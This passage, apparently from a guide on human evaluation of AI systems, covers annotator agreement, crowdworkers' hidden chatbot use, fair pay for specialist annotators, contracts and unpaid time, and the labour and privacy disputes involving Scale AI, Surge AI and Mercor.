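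A small subsample may still give only a rough estimate of agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 items on emotional support. For one quality, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true level could be close to chance or fairly good.

Studies disagree on whether to label more items or collect more labels per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated repeated evaluations using professional translators' ratings of machine translations. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once ranked the systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work and having the same person rate every system's version of a document, so that a strict rater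 affects all systems alike. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) likewise found in simulations that spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them, at all 15 budget levels tested.

Pandita and colleagues, however, recommend that projects seriously consider using more annotators per item. On two datasets about safety and offensiveness, measures that compare the full spread of opinion worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. The recommendations differ largely because they serve different aims. New items are more useful for ranking systems by average quality, but finding out how opinion divides over an offensive joke requires many people to judge it. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not carry over to other tasks, and they could test it only because three translators had rated every item.

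### Annotators who use language models

All these designs depend on two labels coming from two people's judgement. If both doctors secretly ask the same chatbot, they may agree only because of that. On the texts where Nakamura and colleagues' models mostly agreed, any two models gave the same label 98.6% of the time, more often than any two experts did. Undisclosed chatbot use can therefore inflate the agreement figure. It can also mean that models are evaluated against other models' labels, presented as human ones.

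Measured rates vary enormously:

| Study | When and where | Task | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | By June 2023, Mechanical Turk | Summarising abstracts | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | July 2023, Prolific | Summarising abstracts | about a third |
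| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Prolific | Opinion survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025, Mechanical Turk | Opinion survey | 83.7% |

The lower figure for Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, does not show that language-model use fell there, because people are more tempted to use a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract than to give an opinion about drones. The gap between platforms in 2025 is more convincing, because Xu and Malkin gave the same survey to about 50 people on each. They required an approval rate above 98% on both platforms, and this filter did not keep language models out.

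All four measurements are more than a year old and predate the wide availability of AI agents that can operate a web browser and fill in a form. They also cover only people writing text, so they don't provide a rate for doctors choosing between "safe" and "unsafe".

Researchers often rely on weak signs that crowdworkers have used language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and they most often cited an AI-like style and unusually fast work as signs. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models were, if anything, slower than the others, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Copying the question and pasting in outside text was a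 better clue, though not proof.

When an answer is a single word, its style can't show whether the annotator used a language model. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) instead compares annotators' labels with one another. This can expose people who follow a simple strategy, such as copying a model's answers, but catching more selective cheating may require checking many labels against known answers.

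Measures to stop annotators from using language models work only partly. In the July 2023 research on Prolific, asking people directly not to use a model and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The direct request also made the human-written summaries slightly less informative. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

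Organisers should still state what help they allow, since a doctor might reasonably think that looking up a drug interaction with a chatbot is no different from using a reference book. They should also ask afterwards what help annotators used and promise that the answer won't affect pay. Many chatbot users still won't admit it; of the 31 people whom the strictest signs identified in 2023, only 11 did. A specialist project can add a stronger check by having the doctors label some of the repeated items in a supervised session. If they agree with each other much less there than at home, a shared chatbot is one possible explanation.

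## Setting an hourly rate for specialists

A doctor who agrees to judge answers at $15 each doesn't yet know what she will earn per hour. Her effective hourly pay is the total payment divided by all the hours she spends on the project, including training, waiting and corrections. Organisers who pay per item need to decide what effective hourly pay their experts should receive and use that to set the price per item.

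### Turning pilot times into a price

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* explain how to set a price per task. For specialists, the procedure might look like this:

1. Run a pilot with people like those who will do the main task, and time them.
2. Choose a target hourly rate, which for specialists will usually be well above the guidelines' minimum of a local living wage.
3. Add the time experts spend reading instructions, training and reviewing their work before they submit it.
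4. Convert the total time into a price per item.
5. Track completion times throughout the project, calculate each expert's effective hourly pay, and top up anyone who falls short.

Under the guidelines, organisers should adjust pay as completion times change. A project may need to go further and top up individuals' pay. Suppose, for example, that five experts take 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 minutes per item in the pilot, and the target is $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. The median time of 12 minutes gives a price of $12 per item, while the mean of 15 minutes gives $15.

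| Minutes per item | Hourly pay at $12 an item | Hourly pay at $15 an item |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $90.00 | $112.50 |
| 10 | $72.00 | $90.00 |
| 12 | $60.00 | $75.00 |
| 15 | $48.00 | $60.00 |
| 30 | $24.00 | $30.00 |

At $12 an item, the slowest expert earns $24 an hour. The group also averages less than the intended $60 an hour. If each of the five experts labels one item, the project pays $60 for 75 minutes of work, or $48 an hour. The mean price, $15 an item, raises the group's average to $60 an hour, but the slowest expert still earns only $30.

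The median's advantage is that one extreme completion time barely affects it. If a doctor left the page open over lunch, the mean would rise but the median probably wouldn't. However, about half the annotators take longer than the median. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, bases its crowdworkers' pay of $10 an hour on the median completion time, so many of them may have earned less.

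With only five people, the mean depends heavily on the expert who took 30 minutes. Without her, it would be 11.25 minutes. The organisers should find out why she was slow before they set the price. They can correct her time if she took a phone call, but if she looked up every drug, it may be the best estimate of how long careful work takes.

Neither price covers any time spent away from the items. Suppose an expert labels 20 items at the mean pace for $15 each, after three hours of unpaid training. She receives $300 for eight hours, or $37.50 an hour. To reach the target, the organisers could spread the training over the items:

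price per item = target rate × (labelling hours per item + other hours ÷ number of items)

A specialist whose rate is $60 an hour might need three hours of training and then 15 minutes for each of 20 items. A single price per item that covers both is $60 × (0.25 + 3/20), or $24, which earns her $480 for eight hours. Paying $180 for the training and $15 an item comes to the same total and is safer for her. If the project ends after five items, she has worked four and a quarter hours. The $24 price would leave her with $120, or about $28 an hour, while separate payment for training would still give her $60 an hour.

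Unpaid training can lower real hourly earnings. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, about to start a doctorate in literature, who judged chatbot answers for $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, which reduced his effective pay to about $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage.

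Even a carefully calculated hourly rate can be wrong if it relies on expected times. For *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), four students each received €912.60 for labelling 488 documents in one task and 104 in another. The researchers expected each document to take 4 minutes in the first task and 10 in the second, or about 50 hours in total at €18.30 an hour. If the documents had taken 5 and 12 minutes instead, the students would have earned about €14.85 an hour, less than the €15.21 that the research group's own student assistants with a degree received.

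### Checking pay and topping it up

Organisers can guarantee the $60 hourly target in several ways, at different costs. Raising the price until the slowest expert earned $60 an hour would mean paying $30 an item, and the fastest would then earn $225 an hour. Top-ups are much cheaper. At $12 an item, the project would owe an extra $3 to the expert who takes 15 minutes and $18 to the one who takes 30, so five labels would cost $81. At $15, only the slowest expert would need a top-up, but the five labels would cost $90 because the faster experts would earn more. Paying everyone $60 an hour would cost $75 for the same five labels.

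Hourly pay is the cheapest way to give everyone the target rate, but it requires a record of hours that both sides trust, and it doesn't reward experts for working efficiently. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) describe one view of fairness that favours a flat rate per item, because the result is what counts, and another that people should always be paid for their time, which matters most to those who depend on the income. For a benchmark on drug safety, paying for time seems better, because organisers want doctors to look up drug interactions when they aren't sure.

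Software can help check whether a task pays enough. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) describes a tool that clients on Mechanical Turk could add to a task with one line of code. Workers report how long the task took, and the tool pools their answers and automatically pays a bonus if the task pays less than the minimum wage. It estimated the right payment more accurately than the clients did. Because it pools the reports, it is better suited to correcting a bad price than to helping one unusually slow person. Someone running a specialist project with 20 doctors can handle such individual cases by hand.

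Checking each person's pay is important because averages can hide very low earnings. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covers 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the median worker earned about $2 an hour because the clients who paid less posted much more of the work. Only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

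### What specialists are offered and what they earn

To choose a target rate, organisers will probably start with what others pay. Most of the recent figures are for "AI training", which covers both teaching models and evaluating them. A Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), describes contractors who write rubrics that companies use for both purposes. Evaluation projects therefore compete with training projects for the same people, although these rates come mainly from companies with much more money than a university.

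The highest hourly rates are advertised maximums. In late 2025 Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, offered startup chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour for their expertise, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Mercor, a platform that recruits professionals for the same kind of work, was advertising contract roles at $20 to $185 an hour. In October 2026, Bloomberg found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

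Medians are more useful for setting a rate. The job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the advertised rates of dozens of platforms and calculates a median for each. The table compares its figures for early December 2026 with rates in individual listings, which come from Mercor, PYMNTS and gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*

| Field | Rates in individual listings | Median advertised rate at the lowest- and highest-paying platforms |
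|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $100–200 (emergency physicians) | $37 and $180 |
| Law | up to $400 (civil rights attorneys) | $20 and $141 |
| Finance | $150 (finance experts) | $18 and $180 |
| Software | $70–110; later up to $120 | $30 and $110 |
| Science | up to $170 (condensed-matter physicists); $60–80 (biology PhDs) | $90 across all platforms, with mathematics, for US residents |

Gaps between platforms partly reflect where they hire, but even in roles open to US residents, the median advertised hourly rate for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 at Surge AI, 12.5 times the $24 at Volga Partners. Some of this gap presumably comes from comparing different jobs, since the category could include both a surgeon and a bookkeeper. AITraining.jobs is a commercial site that counts advertisements, so its figures don't show what anyone was paid.

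*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) reports a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates for all kinds of work, including jobs that need no specialist knowledge. Mercor gives its average contracted rate as $90, while *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an average of $110 at Mercor in October. Mercor's careers guide, *AI Trainer Salary*, estimates a US average of only $31 for AI trainers in general, based on listings on large job sites in early 2026. These figures are reasonably consistent if most trainers are generalists and Mercor mainly recruits specialists.

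A specialist's earnings also depend on how many hours of work they can get, which an hourly rate does not show. One of the listings that gadallon found offered physicians $200 an hour for a survey that lasted 30 to 45 minutes, so a doctor who got the job earned $100 to $150 in total. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, and Sacra, a research firm that analyses private companies, counts more than 30,000 contractors active each week. If both figures applied at the same time, the average contractor would receive about $930 a week, or roughly ten hours' pay at $90. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures may come from different months, but it is far below a full-time salary at the advertised rate.

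Some people earn a good living. One of Mercor's contractors told a Bloomberg columnist that they would never again make as much money. A feature in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, describes a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. It also warns that any one job lasts only until a model learns to do it.

Pay in poorer countries is much lower, but most of the published figures are for general data work. RESET's *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South* cites hourly wages of up to $2 in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina, compared with at least $18 in the United States. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports an average of $1.22, although the workers were highly educated. The contrast is greatest in interviews described by ADM+S, an Australian research centre. People in richer countries with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400–800 an hour for some tasks, but these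 were rare, and most interviewees did general tasks that normally paid as little as A$6 a day. None of these figures shows what a Kenyan kidney specialist would earn for judging medical answers, so a project that wants to hire one will have to ask local doctors.

### Competing standards for a fair rate

Organisers who know what other projects pay still have to decide what their own should pay. Suppose kidney specialists normally earn $100 an hour in one country and $15 in another, and the hourly living wages are $18 and $4 respectively. Organisers hiring in both countries could defend very different rates.

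#### A legal minimum or living wage

A wage floor protects people who cannot bargain over their pay, and outsiders can check whether a company meets it without knowing the specialist's field. Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, defended its pay by telling the news agency AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

The minimum wage is almost useless for judging whether a doctor's pay is fair. Governments set it to protect the lowest-paid workers, without accounting for a doctor's long training or what she could earn elsewhere. Even at the full living wage, the specialist in the richer country would earn 82% less than her normal pay. The minimum wage can also be extremely low. Software in *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017) looked up India's minimum wage and returned $0.28 an hour.

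Specialists still need a pay floor when their training and waiting time is unpaid, because those hours can reduce a respectable advertised rate to less than the minimum wage.

#### Normal professional earnings

Paying specialists what they usually earn recognises that the project uses their training and judgement, and takes time they could have spent on their usual work, such as seeing patients in a clinic. If the project pays less, they are in effect subsidising it.

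A fair comparison between a salary and a freelance rate includes the employee's benefits, which freelancers have to buy for themselves. A doctor with a salary of $160,000 who works 1,600 hours a year earns $100 an hour. If her salary includes paid leave and her pension and insurance are worth another $40,000, the equivalent freelance rate is $125 an hour.

This standard also carries over any unfairness in existing salaries. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level search tasks, paid annotators $7 an hour and justified the rate as competitive with average pay for teaching assistants at the annotators' universities. The comparison is relevant, but it shows that $7 is fair only if the universities pay their teaching assistants fairly. The standard would also pay a surgeon far more than a nurse for labelling a question about wound care, even though their labels might be equally good.

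#### The market rate

The market rate is the price at which enough qualified people accept the work. Experts judge what their time is worth, and organisers soon find out if they have offered too little because nobody suitable applies.

But people also accept low pay when they have no better option. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that AI companies such as Mercor were scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates. Workers who took the new terms because they needed the income did consent, but their consent is weak evidence that the pay was fair. The advertised medians also vary so widely that an organiser could find a "market rate" to support almost any decision.

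#### Equal pay for equal work

Two specialists who judge the same answer equally well contribute the same thing to the benchmark, wherever they live. Some people surveyed for *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* made this argument against paying each region's minimum wage, saying that pay should depend on performance or merit rather than location.

The usual reply is that the same sum buys more in some places than in others. A rate of $100 is nearly seven times what the specialist in the poorer country normally earns. If a company hired hundreds of doctors at that rate for a year, it could draw them away from hospitals that can't spare them. Organisers might also stop hiring in poorer countries if it saved them no money, and the benchmark would then lose those doctors' knowledge of local practice.

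The risk that high pay will draw specialists away from hospitals depends on the size of the project. A kidney specialist won't leave her hospital because she spent one weekend labelling 20 items at a high rate. For a small evaluation project, this risk is a poor reason to pay one doctor $15 and another $100 for identical work.

#### A share in the value created

A company may use an expert's labels for years after her hourly pay stops. Some experts are also helping to automate their own profession, which may reduce their future earnings. A royalty or a later bonus would give experts part of what the company gains from their work.

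It is hard to work out what the labels are worth. A commercial model may depend on millions of judgements, and nobody can say how much of its revenue came from one doctor's judgement about ibuprofen. Most academic benchmarks earn nothing, so annotators who were paid a share of the proceeds instead of wages would get nothing. Sacra's figures show how much an intermediary keeps, though not how much the AI company gains. Contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so a client would pay about $129 to $150 for an expert who earns $90.

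#### Combining the standards

A project can combine these approaches. Normal professional earnings are the best starting point for a specialist's target rate, because they measure what she gives up to do the work. Market rates help show whether that target will attract the right people, and a living wage sets a minimum for her effective pay once all unpaid hours are counted. Experts who do the same job on the same small project should receive the same rate unless the organisers can name a specific harm that this would cause. A share in the value makes sense only on top of proper wages, for example as a bonus if a company later sells the benchmark.

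### Does higher pay improve the labels?

Experiments with crowdworkers give little reason to expect that a higher rate alone will make work more accurate.

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, researchers varied pay and found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Pay apparently anchored people's idea of what their work was worth, so those who earned more also thought they deserved more and felt no more motivated than the others. However, a quota, which pays people for completing a set amount of work, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent payment for every item.

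Another pair of experiments on the same platform tied rewards to performance. Again, the size of the reward alone did not affect quality or effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the reward for the second was larger and fell if it was smaller. People seem to judge pay against what they have just received. If that holds for specialists, cutting the rate halfway through a project could lower the quality of the labels, even if the new rate would have been acceptable at the start.

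Bonuses for good work have a better record. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk in which such bonuses improved quality on some tasks. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises an experiment by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw that compared many ways of motivating raters. Social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The two best payment schemes added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. One of these schemes penalised disagreement with other workers, which can encourage people to guess what others will say.

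These results may differ because a bonus gives people a reason to try harder, which helps only on some tasks. Someone counting objects in a photograph can count again, but a family doctor who never learned that ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril won't discover it by concentrating. A bonus might still persuade her to look it up.

These experiments took place on a crowdwork platform between about 2009 and 2015, so they are only indirect evidence about doctors and lawyers. They also varied pay among people who had already signed up, so they could measure how pay changes effort but not how it changes who applies. Attracting more qualified people may be the main benefit of higher pay for a specialist project. A project might attract only trainees at $20 an hour but practising kidney specialists at $120. The specialists' labels could be much better even if neither group would work harder for more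 money.

For most projects, the sensible approach is to pay enough to recruit the right people without rewarding haste. A price per item that is set too low rewards haste. At $12 an item, an expert who takes 30 minutes per item earns $24 an hour, but she can raise that to $60 by skipping 18 minutes of checking on each one.

### Prizes, co-authorship, credit and volunteering

Many academic projects offer specialists something other than a wage in exchange for their time. This is still a form of payment, and organisers can compare it with hourly pay by recording how long the specialists worked.

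Prizes are the easiest form of payment to compare with an hourly rate. Suppose 40 scientists each spend five hours writing difficult questions, and the organisers award $2,000 to each of the four best contributors. The prize fund is $8,000 for 200 hours, an average of $40 an hour, but the four winners receive $400 an hour and the other 36 scientists receive nothing. If the organisers also use the other scientists' questions in the benchmark, they get most of their data free. To avoid this while keeping the incentive, they could pay a modest fee for every accepted question and add smaller prizes for the best ones.

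Prizes can also change what people submit. If they go to questions that a language model gets wrong, contributors have a reason to write obscure or ambiguous ones, and someone else will have to spend time removing them.

Co-authorship may be worth a great deal to a doctoral student seeking an academic job, but it's worth much less to a family doctor in full-time practice, and it provides neither of them with an income. Its value also falls as the list of authors grows, because readers are less likely to notice each name. Organisers who offer only co-authorship will tend to recruit academics who can afford to work without pay, even when the benchmark needs practising professionals. Co-authors also have a stake in the paper's success, which readers should consider when they interpret agreement among them.

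A fair offer of co-authorship states in advance how much work the specialist must do and what happens if the paper is never published. The offer can also include pay. A doctor who labels 200 answers and helps revise the instructions may deserve both a fee for her hours and credit for her intellectual contribution.

Course credit differs from pay because the organiser, or a colleague, may also be the student's teacher. Students should be able to earn the credit in another way that takes about as long, or their agreement to take part doesn't mean much. Labelling can be worthwhile coursework if students learn to make difficult judgements and discuss the results, but if they repeat the same simple task for ten hours, the course has mainly provided free labour. Credit also limits the project to people enrolled on the course, who are unlikely to be domain experts.

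Unpaid volunteering is easiest to defend when the volunteers share the project's purpose and anyone can use the result. Doctors might reasonably donate a few evenings to a public benchmark on drug safety, just as they might review papers for a journal. It is much harder to defend if a company keeps the data for its own products. Even with a good cause, only people with spare time and a secure income can afford to take part, so the volunteers may differ from the rest of the profession.

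Organisers can report how many hours were donated and what they would have cost. If 30 doctors each gave six hours to a project with a target rate of $60 an hour, they contributed $10,800 of labour. A team that wants to repeat the project with paid experts would then know what budget it needs. The NeurIPS Code leaves open whether credit or co-authorship alone counts as appropriate compensation.

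## Contracts, unpaid time and disputes

An hourly rate applies only to the hours that the contract counts as paid work. Suppose a data company hires a kidney specialist at $120 an hour to judge chatbot answers. She takes a qualifying test, completes the training and waits for items. After she has labelled for nine hours, the company cancels the project and pays her only for the six hours of work it accepted.

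| Activity | Hours | Paid for accepted work only | Paid for all working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying test | 1 | $0 | $120 |
| Training | 3 | $0 | $360 |
| Waiting for items | 2 | $0 | $240 |
| Labels the company accepted | 6 | $720 | $720 |
| Labels it discarded after cancelling | 3 | $0 | $360 |
| Total | 15 | $720 ($48 an hour) | $1,800 ($120 an hour) |

Most of the evidence on such problems concerns training data, or a mixture of training and evaluation. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50. Nearly all of them helped train language models, but many did so by comparing or checking answers, much as evaluation annotators do. A university that hires 20 doctors directly may have none of these problems, but if it recruits them through a commercial platform, they will probably work under that platform's usual contract.

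### Unpaid tests, training and waiting

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. At those medians, someone who worked all 52 weeks would earn $22,620 a year.

About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.76 an hour overall. The same hours would reduce a doctor's rate from $120 to about $94, which is the same percentage loss but far more money.

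Other findings carry over less well to specialists. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, but a hospital doctor who labels answers in the evening is unlikely to. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Lacking it matters little to that doctor but a great deal to a specialist who has given up a salaried job for this work. A union that campaigns on working conditions may also attract respondents with grievances, so the percentages are uncertain even for ordinary data workers.

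The complaints about how companies organise the work probably do apply to experts. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated completion time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A good rate wouldn't help an expert who is given work outside their field and too little time to do it.

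Unpaid time is common outside the United States too. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who averaged 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. Individual workers at Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, roughly estimated their real hourly pay, counting all their unpaid time, at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. The Brighton man whose unpaid training took him below the minimum wage also spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened.

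A contract can prevent this by requiring the full rate for training, whether or not the project goes ahead, and for any qualifying test longer than a few minutes. It can address waiting time by requiring either pay for the hours experts have agreed to be available or delivery of items in batches they can complete when they like. A small evaluation project can send each doctor all 20 items at once.

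Time limits can leave even the labelling itself unpaid. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that their rate fell when a task overran, and that on some projects they lost all payment for the task if the extra time ran out. One US teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but couldn't identify the other, and faced losing payment for the whole task. The contract should guarantee payment for time worked up to a stated limit, and let the expert either request an extension or stop at that limit and be paid.

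### Cancelled projects, withheld pay and closed accounts

An agreed hourly rate does not stop a company from ending a project and offering similar work for less. Business Insider reported that one of Mercor's rate cuts happened this way in November 2025. The company ended a large project for Meta because of "project scope changes" and, contractors said, soon offered them similar work at a lower rate.

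A contract could require two weeks' notice of cancellation or a cancellation fee, and fix the rate for work the expert has already agreed to do. If the company's own client can cancel without warning, the company can write a cancellation fee into that agreement too, but a doctor who has turned down clinic shifts has nobody to pass the cost to.

Workers can also lose money they have already earned. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier missed a first payment of about $5. The worker kept working until the unpaid earnings reached roughly $20–30, then received an email alleging a policy breach and suspending the account. The worker asked for an explanation, got no proper response and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about unpaid wages but did not answer the specific ones.

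Platforms have reasons to close accounts quickly. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, and a company building a benchmark that requires doctors needs to know that the person using an account is a doctor. A fair contract can allow immediate suspension while requiring written reasons, an appeal to someone who did not make the decision, and a deadline for resolving it. It should also set a payment date and guarantee payment for finished work unless the company can show fraud, which does not include disagreeing with other annotators.

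The company that owes annotators money may also fail. Sama, a data-annotation firm that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, told its creditors in November 2026 that it was liquidating and cited lawsuits against it (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). When an intermediary becomes insolvent, contractors with unpaid invoices generally have to claim alongside its other creditors. Organisers who use an intermediary can reduce this risk by requiring it to pay annotators weekly and provide proof, and by agreeing to pay them directly if it does not.

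### Employee or contractor in US law

Employment law guarantees employees some of these protections even if their contracts don't mention them, but data companies usually hire annotators as independent contractors. In California, employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, payment on time, accurate payroll records and reimbursement of business expenses. Contractors have none of these protections, according to Clarkson Law Firm, which represents annotators in two of the lawsuits discussed below. Employers also pay payroll taxes for their employees.

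What the contract calls the worker does not settle the question. Under California's "ABC test", a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of the following:

- **A:** The company does not control or direct how the person does the work, either under the contract or in practice.
- **B:** The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** The person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

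A company that sells labelled data would struggle to meet condition B, because labelling is its usual business. A university could argue more plausibly that labelling falls outside its usual business of teaching and research, but it would still have to prove the other two conditions.

Federal wage law uses a looser "economic reality" test. Courts decide whether the worker depends on the company or is in business for themselves by weighing several factors, including the company's control, the worker's chance of profit or loss and how permanent the relationship is. No single factor decides the result, so someone could be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

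Specialists are harder to classify than full-time data workers. California exempts people practising several licensed professions, including law and accountancy, from the ABC test and applies an older, more flexible test that focuses on control. It isn't obvious whether an accountant who grades a chatbot's answers is practising accountancy. A kidney specialist who labels for two evenings also depends much less on the company than someone who labels for 29 hours a week.

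California requires employers to pay at least the minimum wage for each hour worked. If the specialist in the table were an employee there, not paying her for training would break the law, even if she earned $120 an hour for labelling. Federal law generally lets an employer average pay over the week, and her average of $48 an hour would easily meet the federal minimum. Professionals are often exempt from overtime rules, so being an employee might gain her little overtime pay. She could, however, claim the cost of a drug database she needed for the work.

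### Lawsuits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Scale AI has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the most advanced of these cases. Steve McKinney, a former annotator, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleged that Scale recruited people by promising $25–40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The complaint also accused Scale of taking periodic screenshots of annotators' computers, docking pay when tasks exceeded its time estimates and moving people to lower-paying projects without notice.

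Scale disputed the claims and denies liability. The court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale or two associated firms while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. These details come from *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The firm thinks Scale settled partly because the ABC test is hard for a company like Scale to pass. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the expense of a trial, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the annotators were employees.

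Another former Scale worker, Chloe Agape, sued in May 2025. According to the complaint, Agape did similar work as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary, within about eight months. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on the day Agape sued. Scale had also faced a suit in October 2024 for allegedly ending the jobs of more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice the law required.

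Surge AI faces a similar suit in San Francisco. Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying its annotators. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that the complaint alleges Surge tightly controls how and when annotators work and does not pay for the extensive training and tests they must complete before starting a project. Surge offered some experts up to $1,000 an hour, so if the allegations are true, a company that advertises exceptional rates may still leave a good deal of work unpaid.

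In May 2026 a worker sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). The following month Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). That request concerns who should decide the case and leaves open whether Mercor's workers are employees.

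Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker. It can be faster, but many arbitration clauses stop workers from combining their claims. If a doctor is owed $1,080, as in the table above, pursuing the claim alone might cost more than the claim is worth. A fairer contract would make arbitration optional or allow group claims.

### Monitoring and the complaints against Scale AI

Companies that pay by the hour want evidence of the hours worked, and many use software to collect it. AlgorithmWatch describes a timer on Outlier that workers pause even to go to the toilet. Monitoring could also help an evaluation by detecting borrowed accounts or answers pasted from a chatbot. But it can collect far more data than these purposes require, and the company then has to keep that data safe.

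Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits in spring 2026 after a data breach at a third party, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Law in Action reports that one suit also accuses Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients.

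On October 27, 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers. One each went to the data-protection authorities of France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two went to Austria's. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale has no main establishment in the European Union, so no single authority takes the lead. The complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which protects contractors as well as employees. They make three main allegations:

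- Outlier placed advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices. Up to 19 trackers followed people as they worked, and some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Researchers found that the data could be turned into a video of a whole work session.
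- Workers had to submit identity documents and face videos to Persona, a verification company, and repeat the checks without explanation.
- Scale did not answer workers' requests for copies of their own data.

Scale calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says it discloses its practices and contributors consent to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

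The dispute over tracking is partly about whether that consent counts. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and a worker who must accept tracking to keep earning has little freedom to refuse. According to an AI-written summary, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the research accompanying the complaints drew on about 35 interviews, 94 instruction manuals and browser traffic from 11 workers. Browser traffic can show that a worker's device contacted an advertising company, but not necessarily whether the worker had agreed to it. Regulators will also need Scale's own records. Unanswered data requests should be easier to prove, because both sides ought to have the messages.

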